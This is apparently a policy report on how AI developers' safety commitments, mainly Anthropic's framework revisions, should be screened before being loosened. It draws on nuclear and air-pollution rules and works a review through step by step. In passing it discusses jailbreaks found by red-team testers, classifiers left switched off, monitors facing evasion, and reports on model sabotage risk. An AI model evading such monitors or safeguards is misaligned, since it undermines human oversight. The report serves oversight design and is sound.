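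Some commenters on the 1999 rule also asked for a broader ground for linking changes, which would cover any changes planned as parts of a single project to restore, maintain or improve a plant's performance or safety. Almost any package could meet that description. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained that it had worried that some aspects of a change could offset others in a combined evaluation, making the whole set appear to need no approval. It thought the rest of the new rule, including the stricter treatment of methods, had removed much of that danger, and it left the details to guidance. The draft guide doesn't include the broader ground. The limits on linking changes therefore come from guidance that the industry wrote and the NRC endorsed, not from the regulation itself.

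An operator has to do the evaluation even when a change is meant to improve safety, or when the regulator required it. The NRC gives the example of its rule that plants must be able to cope with a total loss of AC power. To comply, an operator might connect a new diesel generator, not built to safety-grade standards, to the electrical system that feeds the safety equipment. The generator would help in a blackout, but the connection might make the electrical system more likely to malfunction, so the operator has to evaluate the change like any other.

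Regulators sometimes accept an offset. In one of the draft guide's examples, an operator calculates the energy released in a loss-of-coolant accident as if the reactor were running at 105% of its normal power. Some of its other assumptions aren't cautious enough, but the NRC accepts the analysis because the extra 5% makes it conservative overall. The operator later wants to recalculate at 100% and use the spare margin for something else. Pietrangelo's draft requires an evaluation, because the extra 5% was integral to the approval. Similarly, once reviewers have accepted an improvement as compensation, the AI test should treat a later revision that cuts it back as weakening whatever the improvement compensated for.

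The NRC may be moving slightly towards netting. Nuclear News describes a proposal that would let operators use numerical risk results to show that an increase in risk is minimal. A single figure could then combine the good and bad effects of a change, though operators would at least be adding quantities calculated in the same unit.

### Air-pollution rules that allow netting

US air-pollution law permits netting outright, on conditions. A large plant that modifies its equipment needs a special permit if the change significantly increases its emissions of a pollutant. Under 40 CFR 52.21, the federal permitting rule for areas that meet air-quality standards, the plant can avoid this by subtracting reductions it has made elsewhere on the same site. It does the sum separately for each pollutant, and a reduction counts only if:

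- it falls in the period from five years before construction starts to the date the new emissions begin;
- regulators can enforce it in practice from the time construction starts;
- it has roughly the same significance for public health and welfare as the increase;
- the regulator hasn't already relied on it for another permit that is still in effect.

The plant also gets credit only for cutting its actual emissions. If its permit allowed 100 tons a year and it emitted 60, it gets no credit for giving up the unused 40.

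The rules are stricter where the air is already bad. Under the Clean Air Act, a company that builds a major new plant there must secure emission reductions from existing sources. For the pollutants that form ozone, it needs up to 1.5 tons of reductions for each new ton. Reductions that the law already requires don't count.

Netting is workable here because the increase and the reduction are both measured in tons. A ton of a pollutant does about the same damage whichever of two neighbouring chimneys it comes from, and an agency can inspect both chimneys and fine the owner. A safety framework has no common unit for comparing changes and no enforcer. The conditions are still useful because they exclude the offsets that would be easiest to invent: those that are old, unenforceable, aimed at a lesser problem or already used.

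### The trade in Anthropic's version 3.0

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and moved state-level security to its recommendations for the industry. GovAI describes the new Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap as compensation for these changes. This trade is a hard case for the test because thoughtful people defend it.

#### The defenders' case

A pledge is worth roughly the harm it would prevent if kept, multiplied by the chance that the company keeps it. Anthropic's pledge to pause had an escape clause, and GovAI had already thought the company unlikely to pause. If the chance of Anthropic keeping the pledge was one in ten, a measure that was certain to happen and prevented a fifth as much harm would be worth twice as much.

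The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. A Risk Report has no such consequence. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total risk given rivals' models. The reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and explain why it decided to go ahead. GovAI found no other frontier developer that did this in a structured way.

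External review could add independent scrutiny that a pledge never had. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, they see the report with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect the company's legal rights, and they are allowed to publish their concerns about both the report and the company's conduct.

#### The critics' case

Disclosure reduces the risk of a model being stolen or misused only if somebody reads the report and acts on it. GovAI doubts that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while justifying a release would provoke as strong a reaction as a broken pledge would have. A pledge to pause can also reduce risk before it is triggered, by making a company build safeguards in time to avoid the pause, so the one-in-ten calculation undervalues the pledge.

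Under the draft of NEI 96-07, a nuclear operator has to evaluate even a much smaller step in this direction, such as taking the lock off a valve and relying on a procedure to keep it closed. A public report is weaker than a procedure, since people learn from it only afterwards whether the valve stayed shut.

Anthropic also remains in charge of most of the new system. It sets its own goals and decides what to redact, and outside reviewers can't prevent a release. Anthropic calls external review an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it.

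Some of the compensation wasn't new, either. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It had promised alongside the previous model to write one for every clearly more capable frontier model. GovAI adds that the contents of Risk Reports look broadly consistent with what California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice already expect companies to provide. By the standard of the air-pollution rules, Anthropic would get credit only for what goes beyond these existing commitments and expectations. It does go beyond them by publishing its reports and covering all its public models in them.

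#### Who could have worked out the balance

The defenders may well be right that the Risk Reports are worth more than a pledge few people expected to hold, but nobody could have established that in February. GovAI began with a rather negative view of the update and became more positive as it studied the details, but it still concluded that the net effect would depend on how Anthropic implemented the changes and how other companies reacted. Under netting, Anthropic would have been the only party with a vote, and it would have had to guess at both after already deciding that it wanted the revision.

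Separate tests would have sent version 3.0 to review, and reviewers could have improved the trade. GovAI suggested minimum staffing or investment for the Roadmap goals, and board approval before the release of models above a certain capability. Reviewers could have asked for either as a condition of dropping the pledge. They could also have asked for the Long-Term Benefit Trust's right to request external reviews, which Anthropic added two months later, though no one had made it a condition.

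### Four conditions for counting an offset

The nuclear and air-pollution rules suggest four conditions that an offset should meet before reviewers give it full credit. It should act on the same hazard as the weakened commitment, be just as binding, be in force when the weakening takes effect, and have its value judged by someone independent of the developer.

| Condition | Risk Reports | Frontier Safety Roadmap |
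|---|---|---|
| Same hazard | Partly: they cover theft and misuse, but reduce them only if somebody responds | Partly: its security goals concern theft |
| Already in force | Yes, the first report dates from the same month as version 3.0 | The document was, but its goals lay in the future |
| Equally binding | Yes for the duty to publish; no for acting on what a report finds | No, the goals are "not hard commitments" |
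| Independently judged | Only when an external review takes place | No, Anthropic grades itself |

Anthropic still described the Roadmap goals as non-binding in version 3.4, so time has not cured that defect.

Applied rigidly, the conditions would block some good revisions. The same-hazard condition is the biggest problem. Suppose a developer moves engineers from its chemical-weapons classifiers to monitoring for sabotage by its own models. In invented figures, chemical-weapons risk rises from 1 to 1.5 and sabotage risk falls from 6 to 3, so the total falls from 7 to 4.5. The developer would get no credit for what is plainly a better use of its staff.

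Requiring an offset to be in force already is awkward when two systems can't run side by side, as when a company moves its model weights to a more secure data centre. Requiring it to be as binding as the commitment being weakened would exclude new practices that a developer can't sensibly promise yet, such as external review in February 2026. Independent judgement is sometimes unavailable because the few experts work for the developer or the details are too sensitive to share.

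Reviewers should therefore use the conditions to decide how much weight to give an offset. Failing one condition shouldn't rule out an offset, but the offset then needs better evidence on the others. For the engineers, that would mean a credible estimate of both risks from someone outside the teams concerned.

### Where offsets belong in the test

Reviewers may weigh an improvement elsewhere against a weakening, but the screener may not do so when answering the five questions. A yes means only that somebody other than the proposer should look at the change. That person decides whether the gains justify the losses, and a screener who weighs them first defeats the purpose of the questions.

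The detection question is a partial exception, since a longer testing interval can pass if the same revision makes the tests thorough enough to compensate. The screener should evaluate these changes together because they are linked. The developer still can't use a better classifier to justify a longer interval.

This can delay revisions that make people safer, but the developer can often avoid the delay by splitting the revision. It can adopt the improvement at once if all five answers for it are no, and send only the weakening to review. Then only the part that saves the developer money or trouble has to wait. Splitting doesn't work when the two parts need the same staff or computers, as with the engineers. If the figures in that example are risks per year, a three-month review leaves about 0.6 units of avoidable risk in place, a quarter of the 2.5 that the move would remove each year. This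 loss is a reason to keep reviews short.

Crediting offsets at the review stage could also tempt developers to delay improvements until they need them to offset a weakening. The air-pollution rules reduce that temptation by counting emission reductions from the previous five years. AI frameworks change much faster, so a one-year window seems more suitable. As in the air rules, each improvement should count only once.

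Reviewers will also have trouble estimating what an offset is worth. In the classifier example, an outside panel would have no reason to round up, but if its estimates were off by the same 20 points, it would still approve the bad trade as often as the developer would. The panel could apply the 1.5-to-1 ratio and require a gain equal to 75 blocked requests for the 50 extra ones that get through. An estimate of 60% would fail, so the panel would reject the bad trade every time. But it would also reject half of the good trades, because a report that actually prevented 80% of the harm would pass only when the panel overestimated it.

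Waiting is a better remedy than a ratio if the developer has time. The developer could publish its quarterly reports for a year while keeping the 95% requirement, and count how many weaknesses it fixed faster than before. The panel would then have a record to judge, and the developer would have lost only a year of savings from cheaper classifiers.

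## What evidence should justify loosening a commitment

A developer that can't offer a good offset may argue that it doesn't need one, because the commitment was stricter than the risk warrants. This will sometimes be true, since some early rules were bound to be too strict and others too lax. But a developer has much more reason to look for the ones that are too strict.

"The rule was too strict" can mean any of three things:

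- the threat is smaller than the developer thought;
- the threshold tracks the wrong thing, so a harmless model can cross it;
- the safeguard costs more than the harm it prevents.

Each claim needs its own evidence. The table sorts four of the reasons Anthropic has given for revising its policy.

| Revision | Anthropic's reason | Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0: a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running becomes a checkpoint, no longer a threshold | At the levels first considered, it doesn't call for ASL-3 safeguards | Smaller threat | Exercises in which defenders try to shut down such a model |
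| 2.0: tests every six months instead of three | Frequent rounds crowded out better methods | Excessive cost | Staff time per round, and what the extra rounds found |
| 2.2: more insiders excluded from the security standard | Few employees could steal a model, and theft is not the main danger | Smaller threat | The number of people with access, and the results of staged thefts |
| 3.3: new threshold for novel weapons | The new wording better tracks the threat | Wrong threshold | Cases sorted under both wordings, and studies of what stops real teams |

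The claim that a commitment is too burdensome looks easiest to prove, because a developer can count the useful requests its classifiers refuse. Anthropic's post on the biology safeguards of its Fable 5 model mentions captopril, a blood-pressure drug developed from toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that refused all work on toxins would obstruct research like that. But weighing the burden against the benefit also requires an estimate of the harm prevented, and those estimates vary enormously.

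thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, relays the company's August figures for novel biological weapons. They put the chance that a given threat actor makes a serious attempt at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5–20% per decade. Anthropic treats a total of 1 in 50 per decade as a high estimate and cites others as low as 1 in 20,000. Both ends of that range fit the figures if there are about ten such actors.

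Suppose an attack would do $20 trillion of damage and a safeguard prevents 5% of the risk. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 50 per decade, the safeguard is worth about $2 billion a year, but if the chance is 1 in 20,000, it is worth $5 million a year. A developer could therefore justify keeping or dropping the same safeguard by choosing its estimate of the threat, so a claim that a safeguard costs too much is no more reliable than the threat estimate behind it.

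### What a clean record can show

The most natural evidence for loosening a commitment is a record without failures. If each of *n* independent trials has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate consistent with a clean record at the 95% confidence level, which is about 3 ÷ *n* unless *n* is very small.

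| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Anthropic gave each model eight attempts at one of its biological design tests, according to the system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Opus 4.8. A model that failed all eight attempts at a task of this kind might still succeed on nearly a third of future attempts, and a determined user would keep trying.

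The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Thirty jailbreak attempts that use the same trick are closer to one trial than to thirty. The formula also assumes that somebody would notice a failure. If monitoring catches only a fraction *d* of failures, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (*n* × *d*), so 300 clean trials with 20% detection give a bound of 5% rather than 1%. The quality of the tester matters for the same reason. thezvi gathers from the Risk Report that the UK government's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's own methods are, so a clean result from Anthropic's testers alone would deserve less weight.

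A clean record is worthless as evidence if no detection was running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* adds that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of alerts, so the fault itself kept the alert log clean for eleven months.

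Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search all 133 million exchanges. It flagged 1,197, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from testers deliberately attacking the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 of the testers' transcripts. They found no clearly worrying misuse, apart from a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

This evidence is useful, but it is much weaker than 133 million clean exchanges would suggest. One person can hold thousands of conversations, so the number of contractors, about 50,000, is a better count of trials. Even if Claude Sonnet 5 missed nobody, a clean result from that many people is consistent with a rate of 1 malicious person in roughly 17,000, or 600 among ten million users. Contractors hired to rate answers may also behave differently from people who seek out a model to do harm. Anthropic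 concluded that other, unknown problems of this kind were now more likely, and raised its rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible".

A safeguard can also be the reason that little misuse is recorded. In September, Anthropic (2026) published a threat intelligence report on misuse it had disrupted since December 2025, including biological misuse. The only case involving its Fable or Mythos models was one of illicit distillation. The report presents selected cases, so it can't establish how rare misuse is. If people avoided those models because of their strict safeguards, the near absence of cases is a reason to keep the safeguards.

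### A trial that supports neither loosening nor alarm

A controlled experiment avoids some of these problems. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed the core sequence of tasks.

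In the AI group, four of 77 people (5.2%) did, against five of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers afterwards fitted a statistical model to the pooled results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Neither result is strong evidence for changing biology safeguards, though a developer that wanted weaker ones could quote the first and a campaigner who wanted stronger ones could quote the second. With nine successes in total, a standard approximation puts the ratio of the completion rate with AI to the rate without it between about 0.2 and 2.8. AI might therefore have cut success by four-fifths or nearly tripled it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group. The pooled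 estimate is more precise, but its interval still includes both a modest hindrance and a large benefit.

A null result from a small trial does not justify loosening a commitment, nor does it justify alarm on its own. Loosening would require the upper end of the interval to fall below a level of help that reviewers had agreed in advance to tolerate, and alarm would require the lower end to be above 1.

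The researchers ran the trial between June and August 2025 with models from that time, so a developer can't use it to loosen a rule for the much stronger models of late 2026. The participants were also novices, so the trial provides little evidence about how AI would help a trained team.

thezvi discusses a 1.42-fold improvement from a study of 2025 models that Anthropic cites, which is probably this one. He isn't very worried by a figure of that size, because he expects AI to speed up nearly all mental work. He worries more about a tenfold improvement, and most about AI enabling people to do things they couldn't otherwise do at all. That is a good reason to measure completed work and not just speed, but completion is also where this trial has the least data.

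### How nuclear operators justify extra risk

Nuclear regulators have a more developed method for judging when to relax a requirement. When an operator asks the NRC to approve a change based on a risk calculation, staff use Regulatory Guide 1.174 (Revision 3, January 2018). Its main measure is core damage frequency, the estimated chance per year that a reactor's fuel overheats and is badly damaged.

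| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it, even without a figure for the plant's total, unless the total looks well above 1 in 10,000 |
| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Normally won't consider it |

For large, early releases of radioactive material, each limit is ten times lower.

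Besides meeting the limits, the operator must comply with existing regulations unless it is asking for an exemption, preserve defence in depth, keep sufficient safety margins, and monitor the effects of the change afterwards. Removing its only backup pump would still be a problem even if the operator calculated a tiny increase in risk, because the calculation might be wrong and there would be no backup if the main pump failed.

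Accident-free operating records are too short to establish numbers this small. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, showing that core damage frequency is below 1 in 10,000 per year would take 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, more than the world's power reactors have accumulated. Operators instead count failures that happen often enough to measure, such as pumps that don't start and valves that stick, and calculate how they could combine to damage the core.

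AI developers could borrow that approach. They could measure how many jailbreaks experts find per thousand hours of effort, what share of planted dangerous requests monitors miss, and how many hours it takes to revoke a stolen key, even though they have no credible estimate of the yearly chance of a catastrophe. These measurements could show whether a particular safeguard performs better than it needs to, though they couldn't be combined into an estimate of total risk.

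The rule that riskier plants are allowed less leeway also carries over. If a developer has just raised its own estimate of a risk, as Anthropic did for chemical and biological weapons in August, it should need stronger evidence to loosen a commitment about that risk. Monitoring carries over best, since a developer that lowers a classifier requirement could name in advance the number of missed requests that would restore the old one.

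### Version 3.3 and the novel weapons threshold

On 26 May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for models that help create novel chemical or biological weapons. According to its update log, the purpose was "to better track the threat model of concern", which implies that the old threshold tracked the wrong thing. Anthropic printed both wordings side by side in the system card for Opus 4.8.

| Part | Version 3.1 | Version 3.3 | Would a model now reach it sooner or later? |
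|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does | "Significantly help" threat actors | "Functionally substitute" for scarce expertise | Later |
| Share of the work | Any significant help towards making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | The whole path from design to deployment, as relevant | Later |
| Who uses it | For example, expert-backed teams with moderate resources | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Unclear |
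| Size of the harm | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Sooner |
| Point of comparison | None stated | What such a team could do with the best AI models of 2023 | Unclear, but harder to shift later |

The scarce expertise is that of "world-leading specialists", of whom Anthropic thinks there are perhaps hundreds.

thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls the new threshold strictly harder to pass and therefore a weakening. He is right about the main effect, though "strictly" overlooks the lower level of harm. A model that let a team make something about as bad as COVID-19 could count under the new wording but not the old. The fixed comparison with 2023 is an improvement too, because Anthropic can't raise the bar simply by comparing each model with a better predecessor. But a model that greatly speeds up a team that already has experts could have met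 the old wording and would fail to meet the new one. The detection question asks whether any model could do that, so the answer for version 3.3 is yes.

Anthropic described the change in the system card as a clarification of what it had always meant. It reasoned that its past arguments for why models hadn't crossed the old threshold would also show that they hadn't crossed the new one. But that would also be true if the new threshold were higher, because a model that falls short of a lower threshold also falls short of a higher one. To show that it hadn't loosened the commitment, Anthropic would have needed to establish that any model crossing the old threshold would also cross the new one.

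Some evidence supports Anthropic's account of its intentions. It had decided that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had not crossed the old threshold, citing limits in its open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and ability to sort good hypotheses from bad. Those limits are stronger reasons to think a model can't replace a leading scientist than to think it can't significantly help a team that has one. Anthropic's staff therefore seem to have already been applying something like the new wording.

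Two weeks after version 3.3 took effect, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet judged that it had not crossed the threshold. According to The Next Web, Anthropic took the same position in its August Risk Report. Under the old wording, that judgement would have been much harder to defend, although Anthropic could still have argued that the harm would not go far beyond COVID-19.

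#### The reasons for the change

The Risk Report explains more fully the danger Anthropic has in mind. As thezvi summarises it, well-resourced groups can already make known weapons, so AI adds little to their ability to do so, but it could help even these groups make novel ones. That view leads naturally to a threshold based on the rare expertise that novel weapons require.

That conclusion holds only if missing expertise is the main barrier. thezvi calls that a reasonable primary scenario but worries about considering only that one, since a team might be held up by a practical problem or one missing piece of knowledge that a model could supply. He also thinks making a task much easier matters even for people who could have done it anyway.

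Evidence on this point was still coming in when Anthropic made the change. In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic lists hands-on laboratory knowledge, operational constraints and the difficulty of acquiring materials as factors that remain hard to quantify, and says it is supporting longer studies of laboratory knowledge. If those studies found that trained teams fail mostly because they lack laboratory skill, a threshold based on world-leading specialists would miss models that teach that skill.

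Version 3.3 would have had stronger support if outside reviewers had compared the two wordings on models such as those in Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic would then have had to explain why each case that met only the old wording, such as a model that doubles an expert team's speed, was harmless. Anthropic could also have kept the old wording as a lower threshold with milder requirements, an idea it raises for automated research.

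The practical loss may have been small. thezvi writes that Anthropic imposed "draconian classifiers" on everything biological for Mythos 5, even though it found that the model had not crossed the threshold. He expects leading developers to adjust a threshold if a harmless model crosses it, and to take precautions with a dangerous model that technically does not cross it. Both practices may lead to sensible decisions, but the written threshold would have little influence on those decisions.

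### Why loosening needs more evidence than tightening

Reviewers can agree that a rule was too strict and still find the evidence for loosening it too weak. Similarly, METR (2026) agreed with a conclusion in the automated research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report but found the evidence inadequate to establish it.

How strong the evidence should be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose wrongly loosening a rule does harm *H*, and wrongly keeping it does harm *B*. Loosening then makes sense only if the probability that the rule is too strict exceeds *H* ÷ (*H* + *B*). That threshold is 50% if the two harms are equal and about 95% if wrongly loosening is 20 times worse. The threshold might be near 50% for a change to a reporting deadline, and around 95% or higher for a change to a weapons safeguard.

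Selection is another reason to require strong evidence. If a method wrongly labels a sound rule too strict 5% of the time, a developer that applies it to 20 sound rules has a 64% chance of finding at least one to loosen. Reviewers who see only that rule will think the evidence is stronger than it is, so the developer should disclose every rule it examined.

The serious objection to a high bar for loosening commitments is that it locks in mistakes. A bad rule takes up staff time and attention that could reduce other risks, and some rules guard against events so rare that nobody could ever collect the evidence needed to loosen them. thezvi, who wants a much higher bar than the present one, concedes that a rule can't be strict in the first place if it can never be loosened.

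When a developer adopts a commitment, it can write down which result would justify relaxing it, such as a trial of current models in which the upper end of the interval estimate for AI's help stays below 1.5. The developer then can't choose the measure after seeing the results, and it knows what research to fund. It may still pick a test that is easy to pass, so someone else should agree to the criterion.

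An expiry date on a loosened commitment helps when the evidence for loosening it is decent but likely to go out of date. The original rule could return after six months, or when the developer has a significantly more capable model, unless new tests support an extension. The expiry should apply to the loosening and not to the original commitment, because otherwise the developer could weaken its framework by waiting.

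A trial period limits the damage if the developer is wrong to loosen a commitment. For example, the developer might relax its biology classifiers for 300 vetted researchers and count how many more legitimate requests succeed. This would measure fairly well how much the classifiers burden legitimate users. It would provide much weaker evidence about the threat, because a misuse rate of 1% could still produce no cases among 300 users, and vetted researchers are probably less likely than the public to misuse the model.

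When a commitment guards against very rare events, no trial will be large enough to show that loosening it is safe. The case for loosening then has to rest on the other protections, as the nuclear guide's requirement for defence in depth suggests. A developer might drop one of two independent monitors if tests show that the remaining one catches nearly everything the other caught, including attacks designed to evade it.

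A rule that causes harm needs a quicker remedy. If a framework prescribes a test that testers know to be misleading, the developer can add a better test the same day without anyone's permission. It then has to run both until reviewers agree to drop the old one, which wastes some effort but also produces the side-by-side results the reviewers will need to decide.

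## Which answers should lead to external review

The five answers determine who has to examine a revision before it takes effect. The table gives the rules in the base design.

| What the screener finds | Route | What must happen before the revision takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Five answers of no | Internal | The developer records its reasons, then publishes a redline on adoption |
| One yes, and none of the conditions below | Board | The board approves a written evaluation and the developer publishes a justification |
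| Two or more yeses | External | Independent reviewers examine the revision |
| Any yes that touches a capability threshold already reached or expected within 12 months | External | Independent reviewers examine the revision |
| A yes to the authority question | External | Independent reviewers examine the revision |

"Cannot tell" counts as yes here too. A developer that can't tell how far away a threshold is should assume it is at most 12 months away.

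### Why these three triggers

Two changes that weaken a framework can be harmless separately but dangerous together, so a board that reviews them one at a time could approve both. Suppose a framework has a sixfold buffer in effective compute and requires a round of tests every six months, and each round takes a month. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the buffer lasts 9.8 months, which covers the seven months from the start of one round to the end of the next. If the developer cuts the buffer to fourfold, it lasts 7.6 months, which is still enough. If the developer instead keeps the sixfold buffer and tests every eight months, the buffer has to last nine months, and it does. But if the developer makes both changes, the buffer has to last nine months and lasts only 7.6.

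Because the questions overlap, counting yeses can count a single change twice. For example, a clause that lets a developer switch off a classifier during an outage gets two yeses because it makes a safeguard less certain and adds an exit condition. Requiring three yeses would avoid reviewing such edits, but it would also exempt a revision that combines a smaller buffer with less frequent tests. A few unnecessary reviews seem acceptable to avoid that.

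The trigger is limited to 12 months because a developer has time to reverse a mistake about a more distant threshold. A much longer window would include nearly every threshold in current frameworks. The window also widens automatically when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the window includes thresholds up to nine times the current level, and if it grows 81-fold, up to 81 times.

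A window of two or three months would depend on forecasts that have recently been poor. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR then estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

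A yes to the authority question should be enough on its own to trigger external review, because the board is a poor judge of changes to its own power. Directors may be glad to hand over a tedious duty, and the managers who would take it on usually write the board's papers. The change also affects every later decision the new decision-maker makes. This rule will delay some harmless reorganisations while they wait for reviewers.

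### How quickly a queue builds up

Outside reviewers of AI developers are scarce, so triggers that are too sensitive could call for more reviews than they can complete. METR began its review of one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on 6 March 2026 and delivered the final versions on 27 April, 52 days later. A team working at that pace could finish seven reviews a year.

Suppose one team handles all reviews, revisions arrive at random, and reviews vary a good deal in length. In the standard queueing model, the average wait before a review starts is the average review length multiplied by *u* ÷ (1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of time the team is busy.

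| Reviews requested per year | Share of time busy | Average wait before the review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 50% | 52 days |
| 5.6 | 80% | 208 days |
| 6.3 | 90% | 468 days |

Less than twice as many requests would make the wait for review nine times as long. Developers would then have good reason to call the test unworkable, and reviewers would be tempted to skim.

The harm from triggers that are too lax is harder to notice, because the board approves a revision that outsiders would have stopped and nobody may find out until a model causes harm. When there are too few reviewers, funding another team is usually better than loosening the triggers. With two teams sharing the 6.3 requests, each would be busy less than half the time.

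### Any yes, or a points score

Two other rules would be easier to explain. Under the first, a revision goes to external review if any answer is yes. Under the second, each question gets a score from 0 to 3 for how much the revision weakens the framework, and the revision goes to external review if the total is 5 or more. The table applies them to four invented revisions.

| Revision | Base design | Any yes | Points score |
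|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects a date in a footnote | Internal | Internal | 0, internal |
| Extends the testing interval from three months to four, for a threshold two years away | Board | External | 2, board |
| Drops a security requirement for a threshold already reached | External | External | 3, board |
| Makes a slight reduction under each of the five questions | External | External | 5, external |

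Requiring external review after any yes is closest to Section 50.59, where meeting one criterion is enough to require the NRC's approval. Nobody has to forecast when a model will reach a threshold, and the company's own board never makes the final decision on weakening the framework. But the NRC has a permanent staff and charges operators for its reviews. The rule would also put more pressure on the screener, because colleagues would argue harder for a no if every yes delayed a revision by two months, especially on the detection question, where the answer often depends on judgement. This would be the better rule if AI developers had a funded body of reviewers with short waiting times.

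The points score gets the third revision badly wrong, because a single grave loss can't reach the 5 points that trigger external review. A developer could add a rule that any loss scoring 3 goes to external review, but people would then argue over whether a loss should score 2 or 3. Scores would be more useful after the developer has chosen between internal and external review, for deciding whether a revision needs one reviewer for a week or a full team.

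### What a usable procedure needs

Two people who didn't draft the revision should answer the questions separately, and a yes from either should count. Neither should report to anyone waiting for the release. Embedded evaluators would suit this, since they already have access to internal documents. An evaluator who answers the questions shouldn't also sit on the review panel, because the panel may need to correct the answers.

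Five working days should be enough for screening. External review needs longer. Anthropic asks reviewers of its Risk Reports to comment within 30 days, but METR took 52, which suggests that 30 is tight. METR's itemised objections did reach Anthropic after 19 days and a full draft after 39, and a redline is usually shorter than the argument METR had to examine. A limit of 45 days therefore seems reasonable, counted from the day the reviewers have the documents and paused while they are waiting for an answer from the developer. At the deadline, the reviewers should publish whatever they have concluded, and that should count as the review, so that a slow panel cannot block a revision without giving a reason.

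A revision that only adds or strengthens duties should take effect the same day, with the five answers due within ten working days. If the screener then finds that part of it weakens the framework, the developer restores the old wording of that part and keeps the rest.

Emergencies sometimes call for temporarily loosening a safeguard, such as when a classifier blocks a hospital's security staff during a cyberattack. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), a nuclear operator may depart from its licence if it must act immediately to protect the public and can see no adequate way to do so within the licence. A licensed senior operator must approve the step, and the company must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour. An AI developer could similarly let its chief executive and head of safety jointly approve an emergency change. The developer would publish a notice within three days, and the change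 would lapse after 14 days. They shouldn't be able to renew it on the same facts, and a rival's new release shouldn't count as an emergency.

The hardest choice is what happens when reviewers object. If they can only advise, the developer can ignore them, but a veto would give a small nonprofit control over part of a large company's policy without making it answerable to anyone, and few developers would agree to that. A compromise could use the grades METR gives its own objections. METR calls an objection "significant" if it adds meaningful uncertainty without affecting the main conclusion, and "critical" if it leads METR to disagree with that conclusion. After a significant objection, the board would have to reply in writing before adopting the revision. After a critical one, the old text would stay in force until the developer fixed the problem or a second panel, chosen by the board's independent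 members, disagreed with the first.

### One revision from start to finish

Suppose a developer requires outside testers to spend 200 hours attacking its biology classifiers before each major release. Its safety team proposes cutting this to 120 hours and adding weekly automated attacks. The new text also lets the developer skip the outside testers "where automated coverage is comparable". The developer's models reached the biological weapons threshold a year ago.

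The team submits the redline and the old test protocol on day 1, and two screeners answer by day 5.

| Question | Screener A | Screener B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | No, the tests measure safeguards and not capabilities | No | No |
| Buffer | No | No | No |
| Safeguard | Yes, fewer hours | Cannot tell, since the automated attacks may make up for them | Yes |
| Authority | No | No | No |
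| Exit | Yes, outside testing can now lapse | Yes | Yes |

Two yes answers send the revision to external review, and so does the threshold. On day 6, the developer separates the weekly automated attacks from the rest of the revision and adopts them through the fast lane, because they only add a duty.

The reviewers receive the logs of the last three releases on day 8. Outside testers had found 14 working jailbreaks, nine of them in the first 120 hours. The reviewers ask the company to run the automated system on the same three models. It finds 11 of the 14, including four of the five that testers had found late, and six that the testers had missed. The proposed combination would therefore have found 19 jailbreaks, compared with 14 under the old rule. It would have missed only one of the original 14, which required a virologist's knowledge.

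On day 40 the reviewers publish their opinion. They think the shorter testing is probably an improvement, but five late jailbreaks are too few for them to be sure. They therefore record a significant objection. They call the skipping clause critical because the company would decide for itself what "comparable" means.

The company deletes the clause, reserves 30 of the 120 hours for testers with biological training, and makes the reduction expire after two releases unless the new logs support it. The board approves this version on day 47. During the review, the company released one model under the old rule, which required 80 extra hours of testing. A company racing to release a model would resent the extra work, but it is a small burden compared with the risk that a subordinate clause would remove outside testers.

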